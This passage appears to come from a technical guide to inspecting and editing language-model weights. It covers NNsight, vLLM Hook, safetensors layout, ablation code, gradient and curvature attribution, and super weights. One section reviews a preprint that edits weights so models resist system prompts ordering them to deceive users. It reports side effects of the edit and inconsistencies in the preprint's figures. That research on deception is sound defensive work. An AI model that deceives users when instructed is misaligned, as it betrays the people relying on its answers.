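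NNsight can also send the same code to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on shared machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built it because interpretability research had fallen behind model development. They examined 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. According to the NNsight website, access keys are free and the hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Remote Execution*, in the documentation for the unrelated library lmprobe, states that NDIF only admits users in the United States, so people elsewhere should check whether they can get access before planning a study around it.

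NDIF users share one loaded copy of each model, so the service is poorly suited to lasting weight edits. A user can still test a rank-one edit by using NNsight to add the resulting shift, u(v·x), to the matrix's output during the run. The rest of the forward pass then proceeds as if the weights themselves had changed.

IBM's vLLM Hook is for people who already run a model with vLLM, a program designed to serve many users at high speed. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 4 November 2026) describes three functions. The first saves hidden states (the residual stream at chosen layers), the second saves the queries and keys used to compute attention patterns, and the third adds a steering vector to the hidden states to push the model towards some behaviour. A configuration file lists where in the model to apply these functions. In the example for an 8-billion-weight Granite model, it lists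 41 attention heads, which the user has to find beforehand with other software. None of the functions edits weights or computes gradients.

vLLM's developers have described a way to extract hidden states for training small draft models, so Ko and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that vLLM alone gives no access to internal states. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* more usefully distinguishes methods limited to predefined outputs from methods that let users place hooks where they want. IBM Think's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* overstates what vLLM Hook can do. It claims that the tool would diagnose "exactly which connections" cause a bank's model to recommend a rival's product 1% of the time, but the three functions in the technical document do not measure connections.

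On Apple machines, mlux is a smaller alternative. MLX, the framework LM Studio uses there, can also compute gradients and replace weights by itself. Users can do the same work in PyTorch, which runs on Apple's graphics processors.

| Software | What it can read | What it can change | Gradients | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama and LM Studio | Text and embeddings; token probabilities in Ollama | Prompts and sampling settings | No | Models in GGUF files; also MLX models in LM Studio |
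| PyTorch with Transformers | All weights; activations through hooks | Weights and activations | Yes | All architectures in Transformers |
| TransformerLens 3 | The same, under uniform names | Weights and activations | Yes | About 9,000, with hybrids at an early stage |
| NNsight | The inputs, outputs and weights of every part | Weights and activations | Yes | Any PyTorch model; a short list when run remotely |
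| vLLM Hook | Hidden states, queries and keys | Hidden states | No | Models that run on vLLM |

People who would rather not write code can also use graphical viewers. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) shows a prediction as a graph of the components that contributed most to it. Clicking on an MLP block shows its top neurons and the tokens they promote. In one example, the small model OPT-125m had to predict the last two digits of the year in which a war that began in 1732 ended, and the MLP in layer 10 promoted numbers above 32. The tool was built for GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, which are now old, and it only displays the model's computation. PyTorch with Transformers is enough for editing weights, and the other libraries are mainly conveniences.

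### Checkpoints as editable files

Most open models come as safetensors files. The first eight bytes of each file give the length of a header, which is readable text that lists the name, number format, shape and position of every tensor. The weights follow the header, row by row, with nothing between them. Large models are split over several files, and an index file records which file contains each tensor.

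With this information, anyone can work out where a single weight is in the file. Qwen3-0.6B, an older and smaller relative of the models above, has down-projections with 1,024 rows and 3,072 columns in bfloat16, which takes two bytes per weight. The weight in row 100 and column 512, counting from zero, comes after 100 × 3,072 + 512 = 307,712 others, so it begins 615,424 bytes into the tensor. A program can overwrite its two bytes without changing the rest of the file. The 1,024 weights in one neuron's column are stored 6,144 bytes apart.

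GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp, stores the weights, vocabulary and model settings in one file. Each tensor can have its own number format, and most downloaded GGUF files are quantised. Because quantised weights share scales, it is simpler to edit the safetensors version and then convert it with llama.cpp's conversion script. The converted model runs in Ollama or LM Studio.

### One edit from start to finish

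The following session removes one neuron from Qwen3-0.6B. At 32 bits per weight, the model takes about 2.4 GB of memory, so an ordinary laptop is enough. The first lines load the model and list its tensors.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, dtype=torch.float32)
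model.eval()

for key, tensor in model.named_parameters():
    print(key, tuple(tensor.shape))
```

The list contains entries such as `model.layers.14.mlp.down_proj.weight (1024, 3072)`. Block numbering starts at zero, so this is the down-projection of the fifteenth block. The residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, so each of the 3,072 columns must belong to a neuron. In the Transformers version of GPT-2, the order is reversed and each neuron has a row.

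Next comes the baseline. The function below returns the log probability of every possible next token at each position of a text.

```python
def logp(text):
    ids = tok(text, return_tensors="pt")
    with torch.no_grad():
        return model(**ids).logits[0].log_softmax(-1)

texts = ["The capital of Australia is Canberra.",
         "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain."]
before = [logp(t) for t in texts]
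```

A real study would use many more texts and also save complete answers, which `model.generate` produces. With `do_sample=False`, the function always picks the most likely token instead of sampling at random.

The edit takes one line. The line before it uses `clone()` to copy the tensor, because otherwise `saved` would be a second name for the same numbers and would change with them.

```python
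w = model.model.layers[14].mlp.down_proj.weight
saved = w.detach().clone()

with torch.no_grad():
    w[:, 512] = 0          # remove neuron 512

after = [logp(t) for t in texts]
for b, a in zip(before, after):
    print((b.exp() * (b - a)).sum(-1).mean().item())
```

Writing `w[100, 512] += 0.05` instead would change a single weight. The last line prints the KL divergence between the original and the edited model, averaged over the positions in each text. Neuron 512 is an arbitrary choice, and changing one neuron out of 86,016 will usually make very little difference. There are scoring methods for finding better candidates.

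The original column then goes back, and a repeat of the baseline shows whether the restoration worked.

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    w.copy_(saved)
print(all(torch.allclose(b, logp(t), atol=1e-4)
          for b, t in zip(before, texts)))
```

If this prints `False`, something else has changed and the earlier comparison is unreliable. Keeping the edit requires applying it again and saving the model in its original number format.

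```python
with torch.no_grad():
    w[:, 512] = 0
model.to(torch.bfloat16).save_pretrained("qwen3-edited")
tok.save_pretrained("qwen3-edited")
```

The final check is to load both checkpoints and count the weights that differ. The count should be 1,024, or slightly lower if some weights were already zero. A much higher count means the program has also changed other tensors. If the changes are small, rounding may lower the count.

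### Controls

If the edited model answers a question differently, that alone is weak evidence about neuron 512, because almost any large enough edit changes some answers. Interpreting the difference requires comparing it with the effects of other edits of the same size.

The size of an edit is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the size of removing a column is the column's length as a vector. A useful comparison is to add random numbers of the same total size to the column, which tests whary the specific change matters. To test whether the choice of neuron matters, the edit can also be compared with removing other neurons from the same layer. Those neurons should have similar typical activations as well as similar column lengths, because even a long column has an effect only when its neuron is active. If the chosen edit is no different from 19 random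 ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect.

It also helps to multiply the column by several values, such as 0.5, 0, 1.5 and 2, to see whether the effect grows with the size of the change and whether it reverses when the neuron's contribution increases. Later layers can make this relationship nonlinear, so the effect is unlikely to be exactly proportional to the change, but an effect that appears at 1.5 and not at 2 is suspect.

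The test questions should be different from those used to find the edit, because a search over all neurons can easily turn up edits that score well by luck. Suppose each edit turned the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions into coin flips. The chance of getting at least 18 right would be 211 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 5,000, so about 17 of 86,016 neurons would reach that score. On 20 new questions, those neurons would average about 10 right. The test should also include rephrased questions, since an edit may only affect one wording.

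An edit that works can still cause damage elsewhere. Measuring the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on unrelated text, such as news, computer code and other languages, helps detect this. The average may be close to zero even when the predictions have changed completely at a few positions, so the largest values should be checked too. This test needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which a chat program that returns only the most likely tokens cannot supply.

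Sampling adds further noise because language models normally draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The original and edited models should run with the same prompt format, length limit and temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. Ollama lets users set the temperature and a seed, the starting number for the random draws. A fixed seed makes a run easier to repeat, but chance still affects the comparison, because once the edited model writes a different token, the two models are continuing different texts. Both should therefore be run with many seeds to compare how often they succeed.

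### Programs that edit the file directly

Hobbyists have written tools that change a checkpoint directly, without a Python session. One of them, PickyTrain, works on GGUF files. In *I couldn't afford an A100, so I built a Surgical Weight editor*, Ainix describes it as a "hex editor" for AI models. It needs no graphics card and handles two quantised and two unquantised number formats. It converts the model into its own format and records each change in a journal so the user can undo changes.

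Ainix suggests using the tool to make a coding assistant more concise or to correct false statements, but offers no measurements for either. Users have to know which weights to change, which is the hardest part. Planned features include a display of the neurons that are active during a prompt and the export of edited models to standard formats, which other programs need in order to run them.

Tensor Slayer edits safetensors files. *Exploring Direct Tensor Manipulation in Language Models* (2025), an article by a Hugging Face community member, reports a test of it on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. A larger language model received each tensor's name, shape and statistics, such as its mean, minimum and maximum, and proposed 44 edits, each with a reason and a confidence score. Most of the edits multiply a whole tensor by a factor between 1.02 and 1.05. After editing, the Qwen model solved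 25% of HumanEval's short programming tasks at the first attempt, up from 5%.

A fivefold improvement would be remarkable, but the article describes none of the controls above and doesn't give the number of problems. On the full set of 164, the result would mean an increase from about 8 solutions to 41, far more than chance would explain. On a sample of 20, it would mean an increase from 1 to 5, which chance could easily produce.

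Some of the edits can have almost no effect. The tensor names and the 28 layers match Qwen3-0.6B. In this model, a normalisation step rescales every query to a standard size right after the query matrix produces it, which cancels the effect of multiplying that matrix by 1.02. This applies to 18 of the 44 edits, one for each layer from 10 to 27. The larger model's explanation that they would "sharpen the focus of queries" sounds plausible but is wrong for this architecture. Another edit multiplies the unembedding matrix by 1.03. By itself, this scales every token's score by the same factor, so the order of the scores and the most likely token stay the same.

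The remaining edits do change the computation. Multiplying the down-projections of the same 18 layers by 1.02 alters nearly 57 million weights and makes each of those MLPs contribute slightly more to the residual stream. This may help with programming tasks. It may also be that the original model failed many of them because of the form of its answers, and that almost any small change to the weights would have changed that form. The script for the edits is public, so anyone could easily test this by replacing the scaling factors with random ones from the same range, leaving the other edits as they are, running all 164 problems, and repeating this twenty times.

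## Scoring weights by their effect on one output

The most direct way to find the weights behind an output is to delete each weight in turn, run the model again and record the change. This exhaustive ablation gives the exact effect of deleting each weight alone, but requires a forward pass for every weight. At 0.1 seconds a pass, a model with 0.8 billion weights needs 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years, for a single prompt. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) calls the procedure "prohibitively laborious" for a network with 2,578 trained numbers.

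Deleting parts one at a time is practical when there are fewer of them. At about ten deletions per second, testing the 86,016 neurons of Qwen3-0.6B takes about 2.4 hours, and testing the 3.7 million weights of one down-projection in Qwen3.5-0.8B takes a little over four days. For the weights of a whole model, researchers first estimate all the effects and then delete only the most promising weights.

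The output has to be a single number. A common choice is the difference between two tokens' scores before the model converts them into probabilities, for example the score of "Canberra" minus the score of "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". The probability of "Canberra" would be a worse choice because, if it is already 0.999, small changes to the weights barely affect it.

### Estimating a deletion from the gradient

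Let f be the chosen output, w a weight and g its gradient. A small change δ in the weight changes f by about g·δ. Deleting the weight is a change of −w, so

change in f ≈ −g·w

One backward pass calculates g for every weight, so two passes replace 0.8 billion runs.

For a weight in a matrix, with y = Wx, the gradient is the input that the weight multiplies times the sensitivity of f to the element of y that the weight contributes to. With several tokens, the gradient is the sum of these products over all tokens. The score therefore depends on the weight's size, the input it receives and how strongly f responds to the result.

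The calculation y = 0.5·4 + (−2)·0.1 shows why a weight's size alone is a poor measure of its effect. The two terms are 2 and −0.2, so deleting the weight 0.5 lowers y by 2, while deleting the weight −2 raises it by 0.2. The second weight is four times as large in magnitude but has a tenth of the effect. The estimate −g·w gives these changes exactly because y is a linear function of its weights.

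In ReLU networks, the product of weight and activation also stays the same when a neuron is rescaled without changing the network's output. In the two-neuron network of the first section, rescaling neuron 1 lowers its output weight from 3 to 1.5 and raises its activation for input A from 1 to 2, so the product is 3 in both cases.

The product of w and the gradient is useful for finding weights that the model relies on now, but the gradient alone is a better guide to which weights are worth changing. A weight of zero has a deletion score of zero, but its gradient may be large, in which case raising the weight would change the output a lot. Syed used the gradient to choose which weights to train in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

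The following code scores the weights in one down-projection of Qwen3-0.6B, loaded at 32 bits as in the earlier session, and then checks the ten highest scores by deleting the corresponding weights.

```python
ids = tok("The capital of Australia is", return_tensors="pt")
a, b = (tok(t).input_ids[0] for t in (" Canberra", " Sydney"))

def output():
    z = model(**ids).logits[0, -1]
    return z[a] - z[b]

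w = model.model.layers[14].mlp.down_proj.weight
base = output()
g, = torch.autograd.grad(base, w)
score = -(g * w).detach()

for i in score.abs().flatten().topk(10).indices.tolist():
    row, col = divmod(i, w.shape[1])
    with torch.no_grad():
        old = w[row, col].item()
        w[row, col] = 0
        exact = (output() - base).item()
        w[row, col] = old
    print(row, col, score[row, col].item(), exact)
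```

The last two numbers on each line are the predicted and actual changes. If they differ widely, the output is not close to linear between w and zero, and the ranking needs a better estimate.

### Adding curvature

The gradient estimate fails when f is the average loss on the training data. Training lowers this loss until the gradients are close to zero, so nearly every weight would appear unimportant. Le Cun and colleagues therefore used the next term of the Taylor series. If several weights change by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the loss E changes by about

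Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where the last sum covers pairs of different weights. The number hᵢᵢ is the curvature for weight i, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weight moves. At a minimum the first sum vanishes. Optimal Brain Damage also drops the last sum and all higher terms. Setting δ to −w then gives each weight the score

½·h·w²

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200 scores 1, while a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 scores only 0.2.

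Le Cun and colleagues dropped the sum over pairs because it has so many terms. Their network of about 2,600 weights had about 6.5 million second derivatives, and a network of 0.8 billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁷. Calculating only the hᵢᵢ takes about as much work as calculating the gradient.

They tested the score on a network that read handwritten digits, including postcodes, after training on about 9,300 examples. Deleting the weights with the lowest scores raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights. Deleting weights at random raised the error too much to plot on the same graph. The sum of the scores predicted the error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that, the real error rose faster than predicted, partly because the scores leave out interactions between pairs of weights.

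Deleting two weights together can change the loss by more or less than the sum of their scores. If weights a and b are both 1 and the loss is E = ½(a + b − 2)², each weight scores ½, but deleting both raises the loss to 2 instead of the predicted 1. With E = ½(a − b)², each again scores ½, but deleting both leaves the loss unchanged. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used all the second derivatives and found that pruning by weight size or by Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

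### Outputs that no longer respond

All of these scores describe the network close to its present weights. Suppose that y = min(1, a + b), with both weights equal to 1. Deleting either weight lowers the sum from 2 to 1, which leaves y at 1. The gradient and curvature are zero too, so every single-weight score is zero, although deleting both weights takes y from 1 to 0. *DeepLIFT* (2017) gives this example for a network's inputs, and the arithmetic is the same for weights.

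An output in this state is saturated. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found saturation to be widespread in several kinds of network, including an image classifier and a language model. Their remedy was to calculate gradients at scaled-down versions of the input, where the network still responds. It led to integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, derived from general requirements for a fair score. The method needs a reference point and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual values:

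score of w = (w − w₀) × average gradient of w along the line

For y = min(1, a + b), with a reference of a = b = 0 and actual weights of a = b = 1, the points on the line between them are (t, t), with t running from 0 to 1. The gradient for each weight is 1 while t is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so at t = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 it is 1, 1, 0 and 0, which averages ½. Each weight scores ½, and the scores add up to 1, the full change in y between the reference and the actual weights.

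The scores add up in general, apart from the error of using a limited number of points, but individual scores can still be unreliable. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows an explanation of a bird photograph that scatters much of the credit over pixels outside the bird.

Choosing a reference is awkward for weights. Scaling a whole language model towards zero creates intermediate networks that produce nonsense, and their gradients may have little to do with the working model. Scaling one matrix at a time is less disruptive. If two checkpoints of the same model exist, one can also serve as the reference for the other. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026 preprint) interpolates between checkpoints in this way to score the weight changes made by fine-tuning.

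They also compared several scoring methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of task and model and tests scores for activations, not weights. A program keeps the highest-scoring attention heads and MLP blocks as they are, replaces the others' activations with values from a different prompt, and measures how much of the model's original preference between two answers remains. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the best methods did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. Replacing one component at a time gave results that agreed with the best methods. Confirming results by deletion is therefore especially important when using gradients to search MLP weights.

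Arora and colleagues' own method learns the ranking through training. In each step, the program draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, moves the others towards their values from the second prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. The method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the next entry. On a second measure, which rewards small sets of components that preserve the answer, it beat integrated gradients in some settings and came close behind in others. Learning the ranking takes far more computation than a single backward pass. On an extended version of the benchmark, training took 5,000 steps.

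### Activity under two instructions

Computing gradients takes extra memory, which some home computers lack. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, an October 2026 preprint, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues avoid gradients by scoring weights from forward passes alone. They wanted to stop models from obeying prompts that order them to answer falsely. They asked each of 25 general-knowledge questions twice, once with an order to answer falsely (set F) and once with an order to answer truthfully (set T).

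For each input to a matrix, they measured the activity during a prompt as the square root of the sum of its squared activations over all tokens. Averaging over the prompts gives n_F and n_T. The score of a weight that multiplies this input is

|w| × (v·n_F − (1 − v)·n_T), with v = r/(1 + r)

They set r to 0.37, so v is 0.27 and the bracket is positive only if the input is more than 2.7 times as active when the model is told to answer falsely. For example, activities of 6 and 2 give 0.27·6 − 0.73·2 = 0.16, while 5 and 2 give −0.11. The program selects the top 4% of weights in each attention and MLP matrix and multiplies them all by the same factor, which in the main results was 0, −0.125 or −0.25, depending on the model and the test.

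Unlike g·w, this score does not account for the rest of the network, so a weight can score highly because its input is very active under one instruction, even if that input has no effect on the answer. The score also depends on arbitrary scale in some matrices, because doubling the weights into a neuron doubles their scores even if its output weights shrink to compensate. The method therefore has to be judged by the effects of its edits.

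The preprint reports results for five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Phi, Falcon, OLMo and Qwen families. On Liars' Bench, a test whose system prompts tell the model to deceive the user, the procedure raised the average share of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9%. The share was 78.7% with a steering vector added to the activations instead, and 77.4% with a system prompt telling the model to be honest. On AI Liar, another test, the procedure raised the share from 54.5% to 79.4%. With different prompts, it cut the share of sexist answers to sexist instructions from 57.9% to 24.3%.

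The figures for OLMo are inconsistent. The main table lists OLMo-2-7B, and its five rows average 87.2% on Liars' Bench, but the printed average is 84.9%. That average would fit if the OLMo row were about 60%, the result in the appendices for OLMo-2-1B. On the 1B model, the honesty prompt did slightly better than the edit. On the 7B model, the main table puts the edit 3.4 points ahead of the prompt, but a separate comparison of model sizes puts the prompt 9 to 17 points ahead on the versions from 7B to 32B. The claim that the edit beats every alternative on all five models is therefore doubtful. The edit's improvement over the unedited models is much clearer, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 31.0% to 87.7%.

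The edits had side effects. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, fell by 6.2 points on average. Four of the models also complied less often, by 8 to 29 points, when asked to write false statements for legitimate purposes, such as a story or a role-play. They rarely refused these requests and usually corrected the false statement instead.

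Most of the selected weights had little effect. Only 0.1–0.8% of all weights had a positive score, and the rest of the selected 4% had scores close to zero. Under the preprint's second grader, editing only the positive weights gave 85.0% on Liars' Bench, the same as the full edit. Editing only the near-zero weights gave 65.1%, near the unedited level.

### Curvature and memorised text

The methods so far compare individual weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead scored directions that run through a whole matrix. They wanted to see whether a model's memorized text depends on different parts of the weights than its general abilities do.

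One experiment ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2-7B and recorded the activations entering each MLP matrix and the gradients of the loss at its output. The activations give a set of perpendicular input directions v, each with a number μ for how strongly the activations vary along it. The gradients give output directions u, each with a number λ for how strongly the loss responds to changes along it. Each pair of directions gives a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, and the weight matrix is a weighted sum of these components. A component's average curvature is approximately λ·μ, so it is high if many texts use the input direction and the loss is sensitive to the output direction.

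Earlier work had associated memorised text with high curvature, because a model that has learned a passage word for word loses it after a small disturbance. Merullo and colleagues found that memorised text was associated with low curvature when they averaged over many texts. Each memorised passage has its own directions of high curvature, and these have little curvature for other texts. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average of only 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1.

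Their edit ranks the components by average curvature, keeps the top ones that together account for 60% of the total, and removes the rest. They applied it to the two input matrices of each MLP in layers 23, 24 and 25. To measure memorisation, they collected passages that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens from a 64-token prompt. The edit reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% on passages not used to choose the layers and settings, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on a separate set of famous quotations.

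A method that trains a mask on examples of memorised text reached 6.0% on the passages but only 60.0% on the quotations, so it mostly suppressed the kind of text it was trained on. A simpler edit, which removes the weakest components of the weight matrix without using curvature, came close to the curvature-based edit, with 3.0% and 17.5%. The curvature-based edit did more clearly better on the quotations in the 1B model, with 27.7% against 39.6% for the simpler edit.

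Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, so the edit did some general damage. How much depended strongly on the task.

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same solution as the original, including the final sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. Among facts, accuracy fell most on rare ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies dropped by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed.

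Low average curvature thus identifies directions that matter for few texts, and the model uses them for more than memorised passages. Merullo and colleagues say that arithmetic may depend on memorised sums or on precise mechanisms that ordinary text rarely involves, but they cannot tell which from their results. They also expect that some of the suppressed text would return after further training.

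### Redundant parts and compensation

A weight can score high even if deleting it would not change the output. In the example with min(1, a + b), integrated gradients give each weight half the credit, yet deleting either one alone has no effect. Scoring by ordinary deletion therefore gives both weights a zero, even though the output depends on them together. Both results are correct, because integrated gradients divide the credit between a and b, while deletion measures the effect of removing just one.

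Deleting a neuron can also understate its contribution if a later neuron compensates. If a neuron adds 3 to an output, and deleting it makes a previously inactive later neuron add 2.5, the output falls by only 0.5. Holding the later neuron at its original activation during the test would show the full drop of 3.

The only complete test for redundancy is to try every combination of components, and Arora and colleagues note that n components have 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty neurons would take about a million runs, or 29 hours at 0.1 seconds each, and forty would take almost 3,500 years. In practice, researchers delete groups, such as the top 10, 100 and 1,000 weights, and compare each group's effect with the sum of its weights' individual effects. A joint effect much larger than the sum suggests redundancy.

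The layers with the most high-scoring weights may not be the ones where edits have the most effect. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues repeated their edit on only some of the layers at a time. In three models, most of the effect came from the first half of the network, even though the positive-score weights were spread evenly or lay mostly in later layers. In Phi-4-mini, editing the first 26 of 32 layers achieved 123% of the full edit's improvement, so editing the last six layers as well reduced the improvement.

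### Other prompts, other scores

A weight's score depends on the prompts and the output used to compute it. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the model's scores for both "Canberra" and "Sydney". The weight has a large effect on f if f is the score for "Canberra", but no effect if f is the difference between the two scores. Measuring the first finds weights that help the model name an Australian city, while measuring the second finds weights that help it choose Canberra over Sydney.

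The choice of reference matters just as much. For min(1, a + b), moving the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes both scores from ½ to zero, because y is 1 all along the new line. *XU-RS* (2026), a September preprint, gives a realistic example, though it scores input tokens rather than weights. One medical question included a test result that distinguished between two plausible answers. With a closely matched second prompt as the reference, integrated gradients assigned 52.6% of the total to the eight tokens of that result. Another calculation ranked the result near the 40th percentile among stretches of text of the same length. The matched prompt made a large share for the result more likely, because any token that is the same in both prompts automatically scores zero.

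A component's score also depends on whether the researcher spoils it in a run that gives the right answer or restores it in a spoiled run. Causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts, restores components. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) estimates both effects on the same prompts and reports scores of up to about 1.2 for restoring, but mostly within 0.04 of zero for spoiling. Redundancy would produce this pattern. For example, if the output is min(1, a + b) and both weights have been set to 0, restoring either one to 1 brings the output back to 1, but setting either one to 0 in the intact network, where both are 1, changes nothing.

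Similar prompts can select different weights. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues selected weights using two separate sets of 25 questions, the two selections shared 49–58% of their positive-score weights. Llama answered 84–90% of validation questions honestly with selections from three random sets of 25, compared with 93% for a handwritten set chosen using those same validation questions. The effect on behaviour was more stable than the list of weights, so a claim about one weight needs evidence from several sets of prompts.

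### Necessary weights and specific weights

A weight is necessary for an output if deleting it destroys that output, and specific to that output if deleting it leaves other outputs intact. A score from one set of prompts can only indicate whether a weight is necessary. Weights that the model needs for all text will rank high for any prompt, and deleting them destroys the chosen output along with all the others.

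To measure how serious this is, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ranked weights by size times activity as before, but used only one set of prompts, without subtracting the activity on the other. Editing the top weights then multiplied the model's perplexity by between 2 and 600,000. The subtraction removes the activity that both instructions share, which kept the final edits within the limit of 1.15 times the original perplexity.

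When weights are scored by contrasting two sets of prompts, the score can reflect any difference between the sets. Editing weights chosen with requests for wrong answers in a fictional story reduced lying by 22.2 points, compared with 13.5 points for weights chosen with explicit orders to lie. The score apparently reflected the model's response to being told to state something false, whatever the reason, which also explains why the edited models spoiled legitimate fiction. In Llama, editing the weights chosen to prevent sexist answers also made the model more honest.

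A researcher can test whether weights are specific to one output by also scoring them on other prompts and dropping those that rank high on both. For the Canberra example, suitable comparisons would be prompts about other capitals, other facts about Australia, and unrelated topics. In some language models, a single weight would rank near the top in every case, and it is easy to find because it produces unusually large activations.

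## A single weight whose removal breaks a language model

Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, writes gibberish if just one of its 6.7 billion weights is set to zero. The weight is in row 3,968 and column 7,003 of the third block's down-projection. In Transformers, which numbers blocks from zero, it is `model.model.layers[2].mlp.down_proj.weight[3968, 7003]`. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call it a super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* and list the coordinates of such weights in nine open models. Apple, where most of the team worked, reprints the list on its research website.

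### Two spikes in one forward pass

Finding the weight takes one short prompt and no gradients. The program records the largest activation that enters each down-projection and the largest that leaves it. In Llama-7B, both values jump in the third block. The input spike is at neuron 7,003 and the output spike at dimension 3,968 of the residual stream. If one activation and its weight are both far larger than the rest, their product makes up nearly the whole output:

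y₃₉₆₈ ≈ w₃₉₆₈,₇₀₀₃ × x₇₀₀₃

The positions of the two spikes therefore give the weight's row and column. (A figure caption by Yu and colleagues swaps the two, but the matrix has only 4,096 rows, so 7,003 must be the column.) The following code runs the same search on the Qwen3-0.6B model from the earlier sessions.

```python
def report(n):
    def hook(module, args, out):
        for side, v in (("in", args[0][0]), ("out", out[0])):
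            token, index = divmod(v.abs().argmax().item(), v.shape[1])
            print(n, side, token, index, v[token, index].item())
    return hook

hooks = [block.mlp.down_proj.register_forward_hook(report(n))
         for n, block in enumerate(model.model.layers)]
with torch.no_grad():
    model(**tok("The capital of Australia is", return_tensors="pt"))
for h in hooks:
    h.remove()
```

If both values in a block are far above those in most other blocks and occur at the same token, the weight at [output index, input index] is a candidate for a deletion test. Yu and colleagues deleted each super weight they found and repeated the search on the altered model until the largest activations had mostly disappeared. Most models had no more than three super weights, but Phi-3-mini had six. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B had super weights at the same coordinates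 as their base models.

One of the super weights that Yu and colleagues list is in the 25th of OLMo-7B's 32 blocks, although they write that super weights are always in an early layer. The rows follow a clearer pattern, with all three super weights in Llama-30B in row 5,633 and all four in OLMo-7B in row 269, so within each of these models they write to a single dimension of the residual stream.

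A search with one prompt could pick up a peculiarity of that prompt. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, a July preprint from Amazon Web Services, checked for this with 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In OLMo-1B, nine weights produced the largest spikes in every passage, and the next most consistent weight did so in 63%. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so a spike in every passage doesn't prove that the model needs the weight.

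### One weight against seven thousand

Yu and colleagues also deleted the 7,000 largest other weights in Llama-7B, some of them larger than the super weight, to test whether deleting any large weight would do as much damage.

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.2% | 6.08 |
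| Super weight deleted | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight deleted, its activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Guessing would score about 30% on average. The broken model scores slightly higher because most of the tests are multiple choice and only check which answer the model rates as most likely. On LAMBADA, where the model has to produce the missing last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Perplexity rose 214-fold in the table, which is closer to two orders of magnitude than the three stated in the abstract.

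Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion in five models, using coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues, and the damage was often greater. Deleting two weights raised OLMo-1B's perplexity from 13 to 47,951. Deleting one weight in Mistral-7B raised its perplexity to a value they report as infinite and reduced its accuracy on a four-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on the same test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a multiple-choice score can miss most of the damage.

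### From one activation to the next word

In Llama-7B's gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one from each input matrix. For neuron 7,003, this product is already large before it reaches the super weight, typically at the first token of the text. The super weight multiplies the product, and the result is added to dimension 3,968 of the residual stream. Yu and colleagues call the resulting value in that dimension the super activation. Deleting the super weight reduces the super activation by 75%, so other weights must supply the rest.

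Later blocks add little to this dimension, so the super activation stays at the same position and almost the same size through those layers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2024) had already described such values, some of them 100,000 times larger than other activations, and compared them to biases because they hardly vary with the input. Yu and colleagues traced these values back to individual weights.

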